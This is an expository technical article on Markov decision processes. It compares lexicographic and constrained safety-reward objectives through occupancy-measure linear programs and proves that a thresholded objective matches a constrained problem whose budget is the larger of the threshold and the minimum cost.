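# Lexicographic and constrained objectives in Markov decision processes: when a linear program shows that their optimal policies coincide

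## Two ways of putting safety before reward

Lexicographic and constrained objectives are two ways of specifying what a decision-maker should do when it has to keep some harm low and also earn a reward. A lexicographic objective puts low harm first and uses reward only to choose between courses of action that are equally harmless, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. A constrained objective sets a limit on harm and calls for as much reward as possible within that limit. Both appear often in research on robots and self-driving cars, and researchers usually define both using Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting step by step under uncertainty.

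### States, actions and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions and a table of transition probabilities. At each step, an agent observes the current state and takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. *Markov Decision Processes Lecture Notes 01* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a queue at a service station, where the state is the number of customers waiting. The station can run in a slow mode or a fast mode, and the fast mode costs more but is more likely to clear a customer in the next step.

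A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. "Run fast when more than ten customers are waiting, otherwise slow" is a deterministic policy. A policy that runs fast with a probability that rises with the length of the queue is randomised. An agent could also follow a rule that depends on everything that has happened so far, but it would gain nothing here. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) proves that for any such rule, and any given start, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same expected totals.

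Those totals are what the objectives compare. Suppose that each action in each state brings a reward r and a cost c. The expected reward and expected cost of a policy π are

R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The E stands for an average over everything random: the transitions, the policy's own coin-flips and the starting state, which comes from a fixed starting distribution μ. In the queue, c might be 1 whenever more than ten people are waiting and 0 otherwise, and r might be the money saved by running slow.

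The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives less weight to later rewards and costs. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 44 steps adds less than 0.1 to the total. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and the mathematics simple. But lecturers at the University of Alberta acknowledge in their notes on the theory of reinforcement learning that it may not capture the real decision problem faithfully. The distortion can be large for a safety cost. At γ = 0.9, a collision at step 50 counts for about half a percent of a collision at the start, so a limit on discounted cost is mostly a limit on early harm. The limit also applies only to an average, so a policy can stay within it and still do badly on some runs.

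The choice of starting distribution μ matters. In an MDP with a single reward, some deterministic policy is uniformly optimal, meaning that it is best from every starting state. As Szepesvári's post explains, constrained problems may have no such policy, so C(π) and R(π) are of little use for a comparison until μ is fixed.

### Three objectives

The strict lexicographic objective is the purest form of "safety first":

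minimise C(π); then, among the policies that attain the minimum, maximise R(π).

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops learning algorithms for objectives of this kind, with any number of ranked aims. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a more philosophical defence, deriving a strict ranking from axioms about preference. Its "Safety First" axiom posits an outcome so bad that any gamble with even the slightest chance of it is worse than every safe gamble. Representing such preferences takes a pair of numbers, with the probability of safety first and the expected reward second, because no single number per outcome can represent them. In the paper's example, an agent with four steps left gives up a high reward on its right because going left is less dangerous. From another state, where both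 directions are equally dangerous, the agent goes for the reward.

Reward affects the choice only in ties like that one, and they can be rare. In the queue example, if even fast service sometimes fails to clear a customer, every person waiting makes a future overlong queue a little more likely. The strict objective then requires fast service whenever anyone is waiting, however small the benefit. The operator can save money only when the station is empty, because the mode then makes no difference to safety. Some designers will want that, but many would rather specify an acceptable level of harm.

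The thresholded lexicographic objective does this with a threshold d:

minimise the larger of C(π) and d; then, among the policies that tie, maximise R(π).

Reductions in cost below d no longer count, so all policies with a cost of d or less tie on the first objective and are ranked by reward.

The constrained objective uses a number d as well, but as a budget:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

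An MDP with an objective of this form is a constrained MDP, or CMDP. The objective excludes every policy that exceeds the budget, no matter by how much, rather than ranking safety above reward.

Suppose an agent must choose one of three policies and cannot mix them. The cautious policy has cost 0 and reward 1, the moderate one has cost 2 and reward 4, and the bold one has cost 5 and reward 9. Let d be 3. Under the strict objective, the cautious policy is optimal because it has the lowest cost. The thresholded objective replaces the costs 0, 2 and 5 with 3, 3 and 5, so the cautious and moderate policies tie on cost and the moderate one is optimal because its reward is higher. The constrained objective rules out the bold policy because its cost exceeds 3, so the moderate policy is again optimal.

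### The clipped comparison and its signs

Much of the literature states the thresholded objective the other way up, with a safety score that should be high instead of a cost that should be low. The most careful recent statement is by Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. They take K objectives in order of importance, each a return to maximise, and give every objective except the last a threshold τᵢ beyond which more brings no benefit. Let u and v be the lists of K values that two policies achieve. Then u beats v if there is some objective i, from 1 to K, such that

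- uⱼ ≥ min(vⱼ, τⱼ) for every more important objective j < i, and
- min(uᵢ, τᵢ) > min(vᵢ, τᵢ) if i < K, or uᵢ > vᵢ if i = K.

The minimum clips any value above the threshold down to the threshold. Two lists tie when their clipped values agree on every objective with a threshold and their last values are equal. An objective is "satisfied" when its value is at or above its threshold. Tercan and Prabhu define an optimal policy as one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state, which is a stronger requirement than being best from one starting distribution.

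With one safety objective and one reward, the rule can be written in terms of costs by setting u₁ = −C(π) and τ₁ = −d. Since min(−C, −d) = −max(C, d), π beats π′ if max(C(π), d) is smaller than max(C(π′), d), or if the two are equal and R(π) is larger than R(π′). This is the thresholded objective defined above. The requirement that the safety return be at least τ₁ becomes a requirement that the cost be at most −τ₁, which is d.

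Negative budgets are awkward to read, but they can often be avoided. If the safety signal is 1 at every safe step and 0 at every unsafe one, the cost can be defined as 1 minus the signal. The discounted totals of the signal and the cost then add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, so requiring a safety return of at least 9.5 is the same as requiring a total discounted cost of at most 0.5.

Authors use different letters as well as different signs. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning safe behaviour from recorded data, uses a cost and calls the budget κ. Shakerinava and colleagues, in an appendix that compares penalties, constraints and rankings, write R for risk and C for the negative of expected utility, which is nearly the reverse of the usage here.

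| Source | Condition as written | As a cost C and budget d |
|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | first return ≥ τ₁ | C = −(first return), d = −τ₁ |
| Szepesvári | V(r₁, μ) ≥ θ₁ | C = −V(r₁, μ), d = −θ₁ |
| Yang and colleagues | expected cost ≤ κ | C unchanged, d = κ |
| Shakerinava and colleagues | risk R ≤ δ | C = their R, d = δ |

### Leibniz's ass

Reinforcement learning researchers first used clipping to turn a constrained problem into one with ranked objectives. *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, 1998) begins with an example called the dilemma of Leibniz's ass. A hungry ass stands midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one, a thief may empty the other. The ass is too greedy to accept any loss, so it stays where it is and starves.

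The "watchmen's compromise" is to lose as few plates as possible while eating enough to live. In the model, the ass can be in the middle or at either plate, and each plate can be full or empty, which makes twelve states. The ass can stay, go left or go right. It eats by staying at a full plate, and no food disappears while it stands in the middle. If survival takes an average of R_crit units of food per step, the discounted version of this requirement is a total of at least R_crit/(1−γ), which is 20 for 0.2 units per step and γ = 0.99.

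So far this is a CMDP that minimises the number of stolen plates subject to a constraint on food. To rank policies instead, Gábor and colleagues cap the food total at the critical value. Policies that bring in 20 and 30 units then both score 20, and the ass chooses the one with fewer stolen plates. In the notation above, C is minus the expected food, d is −20 and R is minus the expected number of plates stolen.

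Where the cut falls matters. It applies to the expected total and not to the total on each run. Imagine a policy under which the ass eats 40 units on half of all runs and nothing on the other half. Its expected total is 20 and it passes. Had the authors clipped each run first, the average would have been 10 and the policy would have failed. The constraint they started from is also a condition on an expected total, so clipping the expectation is the version that matches it. (To get a step-by-step algorithm they then approximate the clipped total with a recursive one, a part of the argument they revised in 2004 after a reader found a problem in it.)

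The main criterion is cut to create ties, because a subordinate criterion is of use only if the main one has more than one solution, as Gábor and colleagues observe. An ass that ranks policies by uncut food will nearly always find a single best way to eat, and then the plates won't affect its choice. Gábor and colleagues trace the idea of ranked criteria to earlier work by Mitten in 1964 and Sobel in 1975. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, credit the 1998 paper with the notion of a minimum value for a criterion, and propose instead an allowance measured down from the best achievable value.

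### What it would take for the two to coincide

Recent authors describe the relation between ranked and constrained problems in ways that are hard to reconcile. Tercan and Prabhu write that a lexicographic problem can be solved as a CMDP whenever all its thresholds can be met at once. Yang and colleagues go in the other direction and call solving a CMDP equivalent to solving a sequence of lexicographic problems. Shakerinava and colleagues stress the contrast between the two. Under their discounting assumption, every finite lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every start, while a CMDP may require randomisation and may have no policy that is optimal from every start. Yet in their own example of a path past a danger zone, a risk budget of zero leads to the same path as the lexicographic ranking.

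Most of the conflict arises because papers use "lexicographic" for two different objectives. Shakerinava and colleagues mean the strict objective, and Tercan and Prabhu mean the thresholded one. The definition in *LexiSafe* falls between them. Its first stage minimises cost, as the strict objective would, but its second stage maximises reward over all policies with cost up to κ, whether or not they attain that minimum. As written, the second stage is a constrained problem on its own (with an added condition that the policy stay close to the recorded behaviour), so the first stage doesn't affect which policies are optimal. The first stage may still help in training by providing a safe starting point.

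An objective's optimal set is the set of all policies that solve it. Two objectives on the same MDP, with the same starting distribution, are equivalent if they have the same optimal set.

Equal optimal values do not guarantee that the optimal policies coincide. In the example with the cautious, moderate and bold policies, suppose the cautious policy's reward were 4 instead of 1, the same as the moderate policy's. The best reward would then be 4 under both the strict and the constrained objectives. Only the cautious policy would be optimal under the strict objective, but the moderate policy would also be optimal under the constrained one, because it is within the budget of 3 and earns the same reward. A designer who checked only the rewards would conclude that the formulations agree, and could end up with a cost of 2 where 0 was available.

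Programs that solve objectives with equal optimal sets can still return different policies. In the same case, the thresholded and constrained objectives have the same two solutions, so they coincide by the standard of optimal sets. But a program that solves one may return the cautious policy while a program that solves the other returns the moderate one, and both answers are correct.

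## Writing the problem as a linear program over state-action frequencies

It is hard to tell from action probabilities whether two objectives have the same set of optimal policies, because expected cost is usually not a linear function of those probabilities. For example, suppose a robot arm is trying to pick up a part. At each step it can make an attempt, which costs 1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, or call for help, which costs nothing. Success or help ends the task. If the arm makes an attempt with probability p at each step, it chooses 1/(1 − 0.75p) times on average, and its expected cost is p/(1 − 0.75p). This cost is 0 at p = 0 and 4 at p = 1, so a linear function would give 2 at p = 0.5, but the actual cost there is 0.8.

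The standard approach is to describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Cost and reward are linear in these frequencies, and so are the constraints that determine which frequencies are possible. The problem therefore becomes a linear program, in which we maximise a linear function of some variables subject to linear equations and inequalities.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy π is a table with one number for each state s and action a:

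x(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the probabilities come from following π from the starting distribution μ. In an undiscounted task that ends, x(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes a in s. With discounting, taking a in s at step t adds γᵗ to the count instead of 1. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, recall that this is also an ordinary expected count for a process that stops with probability 1 − γ after every step. Such a process is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so x(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes a in s before it stops.

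To see that reward is linear in x, take the expected reward at step t, which is the sum of P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a) r(s,a) over all pairs. Multiplying by γᵗ, adding up over time and collecting the terms for each pair gives

R(π) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

and, in the same way, C(π) = Σ x(s,a) c(s,a).

The entries of a discounted table add up to 1/(1−γ). Some authors, including Szepesvári in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, multiply every entry by 1 − γ to make the table a probability distribution. The budget must then be multiplied by 1 − γ too. At γ = 0.9, leaving it unscaled makes the limit ten times too loose.

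### The flow equations

Not every table of non-negative numbers comes from a policy, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. Fix a state s. The total Σₐ x(s,a) is the discounted number of visits to s. Step 0 contributes μ(s). Any later visit follows some action a′ in some state s′ one step earlier, which led to s with probability P(s | s′,a′), and the extra step costs one factor of γ. So for every state s,

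Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′,a′). These are the flow equations, one per state. Nothing in the derivation depends on how the agent chooses its actions, so they hold even for a rule that uses the whole history.

### Getting a policy back

The converse is also true: every non-negative solution of the flow equations is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, one that looks only at the current state. The policy is

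π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σ_b x(s,b)

wherever the denominator is positive, and anything at all elsewhere.

To prove it, write x(s) for the total Σₐ x(s,a). The formula makes x(s,a) equal to x(s)π(a|s), so the flow equations turn into equations for the state totals alone:

x(s) = μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′) P_π(s | s′)

where P_π(s | s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s under π. The state totals of π's own occupancy measure satisfy the same equations, and the equations have only one solution. If z is the difference between two solutions, then z(s) = γ Σ z(s′) P_π(s | s′), so the absolute values of z add up to at most γ times their own sum, which is possible only if z is zero everywhere. The state totals therefore agree, and multiplying them by π(a|s) shows that the whole tables agree.

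The occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy satisfies the flow equations, so the formula yields a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure and hence the same C and R. This is the argument behind Szepesvári's result that policies need no memory. A search over solutions of the flow equations therefore covers every achievable combination of cost and reward.

The formula gives 0/0 in a state that the agent never visits. Tercan and Ozay (2025) point out in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that any choice works there because the state is unreachable. The choice affects neither C nor R from the given start, but it means that many policies can have the same table.

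The uniqueness step used γ < 1 and can fail without discounting. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) constructs examples in which no stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as a given time-dependent one. The step still holds if the model has finitely many states and terminates under every policy. The process then always has a positive probability of ending within a fixed number of steps, which shrinks z to zero just as discounting does.

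### The program

The constrained problem is now

maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to

- the flow equation for every state,
- Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d,
- x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The number of variables is the number of state-action pairs. The budget takes up a single row, and each further budget would add one more. (The program also has a dual, in which the budget row carries a price, the Lagrange multiplier.)

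Ranked objectives use the same variables. For the strict lexicographic objective, the first program minimises Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) subject only to the flow equations and x ≥ 0, which gives the minimum attainable cost, C_min. The second program maximises the reward with the extra constraint Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ C_min. The thresholded objective first minimises the larger of C and d. This is not linear, but an equivalent linear program adds a variable u and minimises it subject to u ≥ Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) and u ≥ d. If the smallest possible u is u*, the second program maximises reward subject to a cost of at most u*. The formulations therefore maximise reward over x satisfying the same flow equations and differ only in the limit on cost.

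### The running example

We will use a small example from here on. An agent begins in a start state, where its only action has cost 1 and reward 0 and leads to state A or state B with probability ½ each. In either state, the agent can choose a safe action, with cost 0 and reward 0, or a risky action, with cost 2 and a reward of 4 at A or 10 at B. The task ends after either action. There is no discounting.

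The program is

maximise 4x(A,risky) + 10x(B,risky)

subject to

- x(start) = 1
- x(A,safe) + x(A,risky) = ½ x(start)
- x(B,safe) + x(B,risky) = ½ x(start)
- x(start) + 2x(A,risky) + 2x(B,risky) ≤ d
- all five variables ≥ 0.

Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of taking the risk at A and at B. The agent reaches each state half the time, so x(A,risky) = p_A/2 and x(B,risky) = p_B/2. Substituting these into the cost and the reward gives

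C = 1 + 2(p_A/2) + 2(p_B/2) = 1 + p_A + p_B

R = 4(p_A/2) + 10(p_B/2) = 2p_A + 5p_B

Unlike the robot arm's cost, these are linear in the action probabilities as well, because the agent's choices don't affect how often it reaches A or B. There are four deterministic policies:

| At A | At B | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 1 | 0 |
| risky | safe | 2 | 2 |
| safe | risky | 2 | 5 |
| risky | risky | 3 | 7 |

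The agent can't avoid the cost of 1 at the start, so C_min = 1, and only the policy that is safe in both states attains it.

### Corners, edges and mixtures

Without the budget, the flow equations of the example leave two numbers free, x(A,risky) and x(B,risky), each of which can take any value from 0 to ½. The possible tables form a square whose four corners correspond to the four deterministic policies.

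In larger problems too, the solutions of the flow equations with x ≥ 0 form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. A vertex is a point of the polytope that does not lie between two other points of it. Every vertex comes from a deterministic policy. This follows from a standard fact of linear programming, that a vertex has no more positive entries than there are independent equations. Suppose the agent visits k states. The equation for an unvisited state reduces to 0 = 0 once the zero entries are removed, so at most k independent equations remain and the vertex has at most k positive entries. Each visited state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one, which means the agent always takes the same action there.

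Conversely, every deterministic policy gives a vertex. If its table lay between two others, both would be zero wherever it is zero. Both would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they reach, so all three tables would be identical. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that vertices with finite entries come from deterministic policies even when there are infinitely many states and some policies never finish.

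Points between vertices represent mixtures of policies. If an agent chooses at random once, at the start, and follows policy 1 with probability b and policy 2 otherwise, its occupancy measure is b times that of policy 1 plus (1 − b) times that of policy 2. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum ask when a randomised policy "can be split" into simpler ones in this way.

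An agent that flips its coin at each visit instead will usually need a different probability. Suppose the two policies differ in one state only, which the first visits n₁ times on average and the second n₂ times. The recovery formula gives the probability of following policy 1 there as

α = b n₁ / (b n₁ + (1 − b) n₂)

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for long-run averages. For the robot arm, suppose b = ½. An arm that always tries reaches the choice four times on average, and one that always calls for help reaches it once, so α = 2/2.5 = 0.8. The expected cost at p = 0.8 is 2, halfway between 0 and 4. The two ways of mixing have the same expected totals, though individual runs look different.

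Because C and R are linear in x, the set of pairs (C, R) that policies can achieve is a linear image of the polytope, and so it is a convex polygon. Each of its corners comes from a deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove this for discounted problems with any number of objectives, assuming that every state has a positive probability of being the start state. The set is a polygon even without that assumption, since a linear image of a polytope is always a polytope.

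In the example, the polygon is a parallelogram with corners (1, 0), (2, 2), (3, 7) and (2, 5). The best achievable rewards lie along its upper edges, which run from (1, 0) through (2, 5) to (3, 7). Along these edges, the agent switches to the risky action first at B and then at A, so each edge changes the action in one state. Li and colleagues prove that the policies at neighbouring corners of the best trade-offs "almost surely" differ in only one state, meaning for almost all transition probabilities and rewards. Raising the reward for the risky action at A from 4 to 10 creates an exception, because the polygon collapses to a line from (1, 0) to (3, 10). The policies at its two ends differ in both states, and the other two deterministic policies both land on its midpoint.

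### Why an optimal policy may have to randomise

A linear program with a bounded feasible set has an optimal solution at a vertex. Without a budget constraint, that vertex corresponds to a deterministic policy. But the budget constraint cuts through the polytope and can create new vertices partway along its edges.

When d = 1.5 in the example, the budget row becomes x(A,risky) + x(B,risky) ≤ ¼, which cuts the square down to a triangle. The one corner left from the square is the policy that is safe in both states. It is the only deterministic policy within the budget, and it earns 0. At the two new corners, the agent takes the risk half the time in one state and never in the other. It earns 1 if it takes the risk at A and 2.5, the optimum, if it takes the risk at B.

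An optimal policy can use the whole budget without randomising. At d = 2, the cut passes through two of the square's old corners. The optimal policy takes the risk at B and plays safe at A, so it is deterministic even though it uses the whole budget. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) therefore overstate the case in the introduction to *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, where they write that the optimal policy is stochastic when a constraint is active. They later write, correctly, that it may be stochastic.

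One randomisation per constraint is enough. With N budget rows, a vertex has at most k + N positive entries by the earlier count, where k is again the number of visited states. Each visited state needs at least one, which leaves at most N for additional actions. An optimal policy might mix two actions in each of N states, or N + 1 actions in one state. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) gives a version of this count for tasks of fixed length. It assumes every state is visited, but the equations of unvisited states drop out, so the bound holds without that assumption. The bound applies to optimal vertices, so if several solutions tie, some optimal policies may randomise more.

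The same limit can be stated in terms of choosing a policy at random at the start. For problems that are sure to end, *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a theorem of Feinberg and Rothblum that, with W constraints, some optimal solution is an initial randomisation over W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. The optimum at d = 1.5 fits this, as an even mixture of "safe in both states" and "risky at B only".

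Non-binding and duplicate constraints require no extra randomization. For long-run averages, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) therefore sharpens the bound to r + 1 policies, where r is the number of linearly independent binding constraints. Matching an arbitrary policy can take more policies than matching an optimal one. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) show that d + 1 deterministic policies suffice to match any policy on d criteria (here d is not the budget). With one cost and one reward, three policies suffice because any point inside a polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners. An optimum under a binding budget lies on an edge, so two are enough.

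Some designers will not accept a randomised policy. Szepesvári notes that randomisation raises questions of accountability and explanation, for example in autonomous driving. But requiring a deterministic policy can reduce the reward by as much as the gap between the best and the worst policy. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it.

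Szepesvári's proof turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a graph has a round trip that visits each of its N vertices exactly once, into a constrained MDP. Let the vertices be states and the outgoing edges actions, and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent leaves its starting vertex. A deterministic policy either never returns to that vertex, for a discounted total of 1, or returns every m steps, for a total of 1/(1−γᵐ). An upper and a lower bound on the total can force it to equal 1/(1−γᴺ), and a deterministic policy that satisfies both constraints follows a round trip through every vertex. If randomised policies are allowed, a linear program can decide whether any policy satisfies the constraints.

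Whether the agent needs to randomise also depends on how coarse the states are. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that deterministic policies achieve everything that randomised ones do if no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any transition. Suppose the agent at B in the example could also read a thermometer whose last digits are pure noise. It could then take the risk only when those digits fall in the lower half of their range, a deterministic rule that has it taking the risk half the time.

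### Finite horizons and long-run averages

In a task with a fixed number of steps H, the best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the table needs a time index. Efroni and colleagues use a variable for each step, state and action. The flow equations link each step to the one before, starting from μ, and the recovery formula gives a separate rule for each step. The running example also has a fixed length, but it needs no time index because no state can occur at two different steps. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) recasts a fixed-length problem as a discounted one and carries over the bound of one random action per constraint. Mifrani and Noll (2025) study fixed-length problems with several rewards in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*. They use a linear program with several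 objectives to list every deterministic policy that no other policy beats.

For long-run averages, x(s,a) is the fraction of time that the agent spends taking a in s. The flow equations no longer include the starting distribution or the discount factor and require only that arrivals balance departures. An extra constraint makes the fractions add up to 1. This change is harmless in a unichain model, where every stationary policy has just one group of states that the agent keeps returning to. Luo and Pappas show that the vertices are again the deterministic policies, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) notes that the averages do not depend on where the agent starts.

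A zero entry means that the agent spends a negligible share of its time in a state. Outside unichain models, the action chosen in that state can still matter, because the agent may start there and its action may decide which part of the model it ends up in. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (Yu, 2019) describes the solution of such a program as a policy paired with a matching distribution over states, which may determine the policy for only some of the states. Vertices also need not correspond to deterministic policies. Kallenberg (2013) gives examples with several recurrent groups in which an optimal vertex has more than one positive entry in the same state, even without a budget row.

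## Testing whether one safety threshold and one cost budget give the same policies

With one cost and one threshold, the thresholded and constrained objectives can differ only in how much cost they allow. To find out whether they do, it is enough to compare the threshold d with the minimum attainable cost C_min:

**The thresholded objective with threshold d has the same optimal set as the constrained problem with budget max(d, C_min).**

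This larger number is the effective budget, b. If some policy meets the threshold, b equals d, and the two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies. If no policy meets it, b equals C_min, and the constrained problem with budget d has no solution, while the thresholded objective still has one.

### Why the optimal sets are equal

The thresholded objective first minimises max(C(π), d). The minimum is b, because no policy has a cost below C_min and a policy with cost C_min attains b. The policies that tie at this minimum are those with C(π) ≤ b, since d ≤ b by definition. The objective then maximises R over these policies, which is the constrained problem with budget b.

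The proof treats C and R as two numbers attached to each policy and doesn't use convexity or linearity, so it holds whether the policy class is all randomised policies, only deterministic ones, or a short list of hand-written controllers. C could also be the worst cost over all runs instead of an average, as long as both objectives use the same C. The choice of policy class can change which policies are optimal, but the change is the same for both objectives. In the running example with d = 1.5, banning randomisation lowers the best reward from 2.5 to 0 under both objectives.

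The proof needs some policy to attain C_min. In a finite discounted MDP one always does, because a linear function on a bounded polytope reaches its minimum at a vertex. But the condition can fail if only a restricted class of policies is allowed. For example, Tercan and Prabhu suggest ensuring that tasks end by allowing only policies that give every action a positive probability. In the running example, every such policy would cost more than 1, though its cost could be arbitrarily close to 1. At a threshold of 1 or less, neither the thresholded objective nor the constrained problem with budget 1 would then have an optimal policy.

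We can prove the equality without the linear program, but we need the program to compute C_min and the best reward, to find how the best reward changes with the budget, and to identify which policies tie.

### Earlier statements, and algorithms that clip state by state

Tercan and Prabhu observe that a lexicographic problem can be solved as a CMDP when some policy meets all its thresholds, because the order of the constraints then no longer matters. Their observation covers the case d ≥ C_min.

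Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also cover thresholds that no policy can meet. They study controllers that must keep the probability of breaking a constraint below a limit. Their comparison replaces each constraint cost Q with max(K, Q), where K is the limit, just as the thresholded objective replaces C with max(C, d). They state that the lexicographic optimum solves the constrained problem if that problem has a solution, and that the ranking otherwise gives a policy that breaks a limit. This is slightly weaker than stating that the two problems have the same optimal policies, because it allows solutions of the constrained problem that are not lexicographically optimal. Their constrained problem is also stricter than a CMDP, since the limit must hold from every state, not just on average over the starting distribution.

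Their algorithm does not always do what they state. In each state, it keeps the actions whose expected future cost is at most K and picks the best one for the main objective. In the running example with K = 2, the risky action has an expected future cost of exactly 2 from both A and B, so the algorithm allows it in both states and the agent always takes it. The agent's expected cost from the start is then 3, even though a policy that takes the risk only at B would keep the expected cost within 2 from every state.

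The recursive approximation of Gábor and colleagues errs in the other direction. If chance decides at the first step whether the ass goes on to eat 40 units of food or none, the recursion clips before averaging and rejects a policy that meets the requirement of 20. Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may lose optimal solutions to the original problem. The equality above holds between objectives that clip the total once, from the start, so an algorithm that clips along the way may solve a different problem.

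### The test as a procedure

For a model with known transition probabilities, the test takes two linear programs:

1. Minimise Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) subject to the flow equations and x ≥ 0. The optimal value is C_min.
2. Compare C_min with d and set b to the larger of the two. If d is below C_min, record that no policy meets the threshold.
3. Maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) subject to the same equations and Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ b.

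The last program gives the optimal policies of the thresholded objective. These are also the optimal policies of the constrained problem with budget d, unless step 2 found the threshold unattainable. A designer who expects d to be attainable can save time by starting with step 3, using budget d. If the solver finds a solution, d is at least C_min and step 1 is unnecessary.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, use a similar sequence for tasks in which an agent must reach a goal. Their method minimises the top-ranked cost, limits that cost to its minimum plus any permitted slack, and then minimises the next cost. They see an advantage in ranking costs because an optimal policy exists under mild conditions, whereas a constrained problem has no solution if a constraint is too tight. Each stage's solution satisfies the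 next stage's constraints, so the next stage always has at least one feasible policy.

But the advantage comes from measuring C_min before fixing the limit, and a constrained problem with budget max(d, C_min) has it too. A method that can fail can also be useful, because when a solver reports that a budget is infeasible, the designer learns that the safety target is out of reach. A program for the thresholded objective returns a policy even then. At d = 0.5 in the running example, that policy has cost 1, twice the threshold, and the output may not flag this, which is why step 2 includes a record.

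In tasks without discounting, the safest policy may never reach the goal. To guarantee an optimal policy that does, Miura and colleagues assume that at least one policy reaches the goal from every state, and that any policy that might not reach it has infinite cost on the top-ranked objective. Travel time satisfies the second assumption, but a safety cost often won't. For example, a robot that never moves hits nobody, so its collision cost is 0 even though it never reaches the goal.

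### From an unreachable threshold to a generous one

As d rises, the comparison changes at C_min and again at C_peak, the lowest cost of any policy that earns the highest reward available without a budget. Two more linear programs find C_peak. The first maximises reward with no budget, and the second minimises cost while keeping reward at that maximum. In the running example, C_min is 1 and C_peak is 3.

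The table gives the results for five thresholds. The policy and its cost are those of the thresholded objective.

| d | Effective budget | Optimal policy | C | Thresholded R | Constrained R | Strict R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | safe at A and B | 1 | 0 | no solution | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | safe at A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | safe at A, risky half the time at B | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
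| 2 | 2 | safe at A, risky at B | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | risky at A and B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

**d below C_min.** At d = 0.5, every policy's cost exceeds the threshold, so clipping changes none of them, and the thresholded objective ranks policies as the strict objective does. Only the policy that is safe in both states has the minimum cost of 1, so there are no ties to break by reward. The constrained problem has no solution because the agent can't avoid the cost at the start.

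When the budget d equals the minimum cost C_min, which is 1 here, the policies within the budget are exactly those that attain the minimum cost. All three objectives then have the same optimal set.

When d is between C_min and C_peak, policies with costs from C_min to d tie because their costs all clip to d. At d = 1.5, these costs range from 1 to 1.5. The agent uses the extra 0.5 at B, where the same extra cost yields more reward than at A. At d = 2, it can take the risk at B every time.

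When policies can randomise, every optimal policy in this range uses the whole budget d. Suppose an optimal policy had an expected cost below d. It would earn less than the highest possible reward, because every policy that earns that reward costs at least C_peak, which is more than d. Following one of those policies with a small enough probability, and the original policy otherwise, would earn more and keep the expected cost within d. So the original policy was not optimal.

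**When d is at or above C_peak**, the budget does not limit reward. At d = 4, the agent takes both risks, earns the maximum of 7 and leaves 1 unit of budget unspent. Raising d further does not change what the agent does. The thresholded and constrained objectives still have the same optimal set, because the proof does not assume that the threshold limits reward.

### Active and binding constraints

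The result at d = 4 shows that the two formulations can give the same policies even when the optimal policy leaves some of the budget unused. Treating unused budget as a sign that they differ conflates two properties that authors do not always name consistently.

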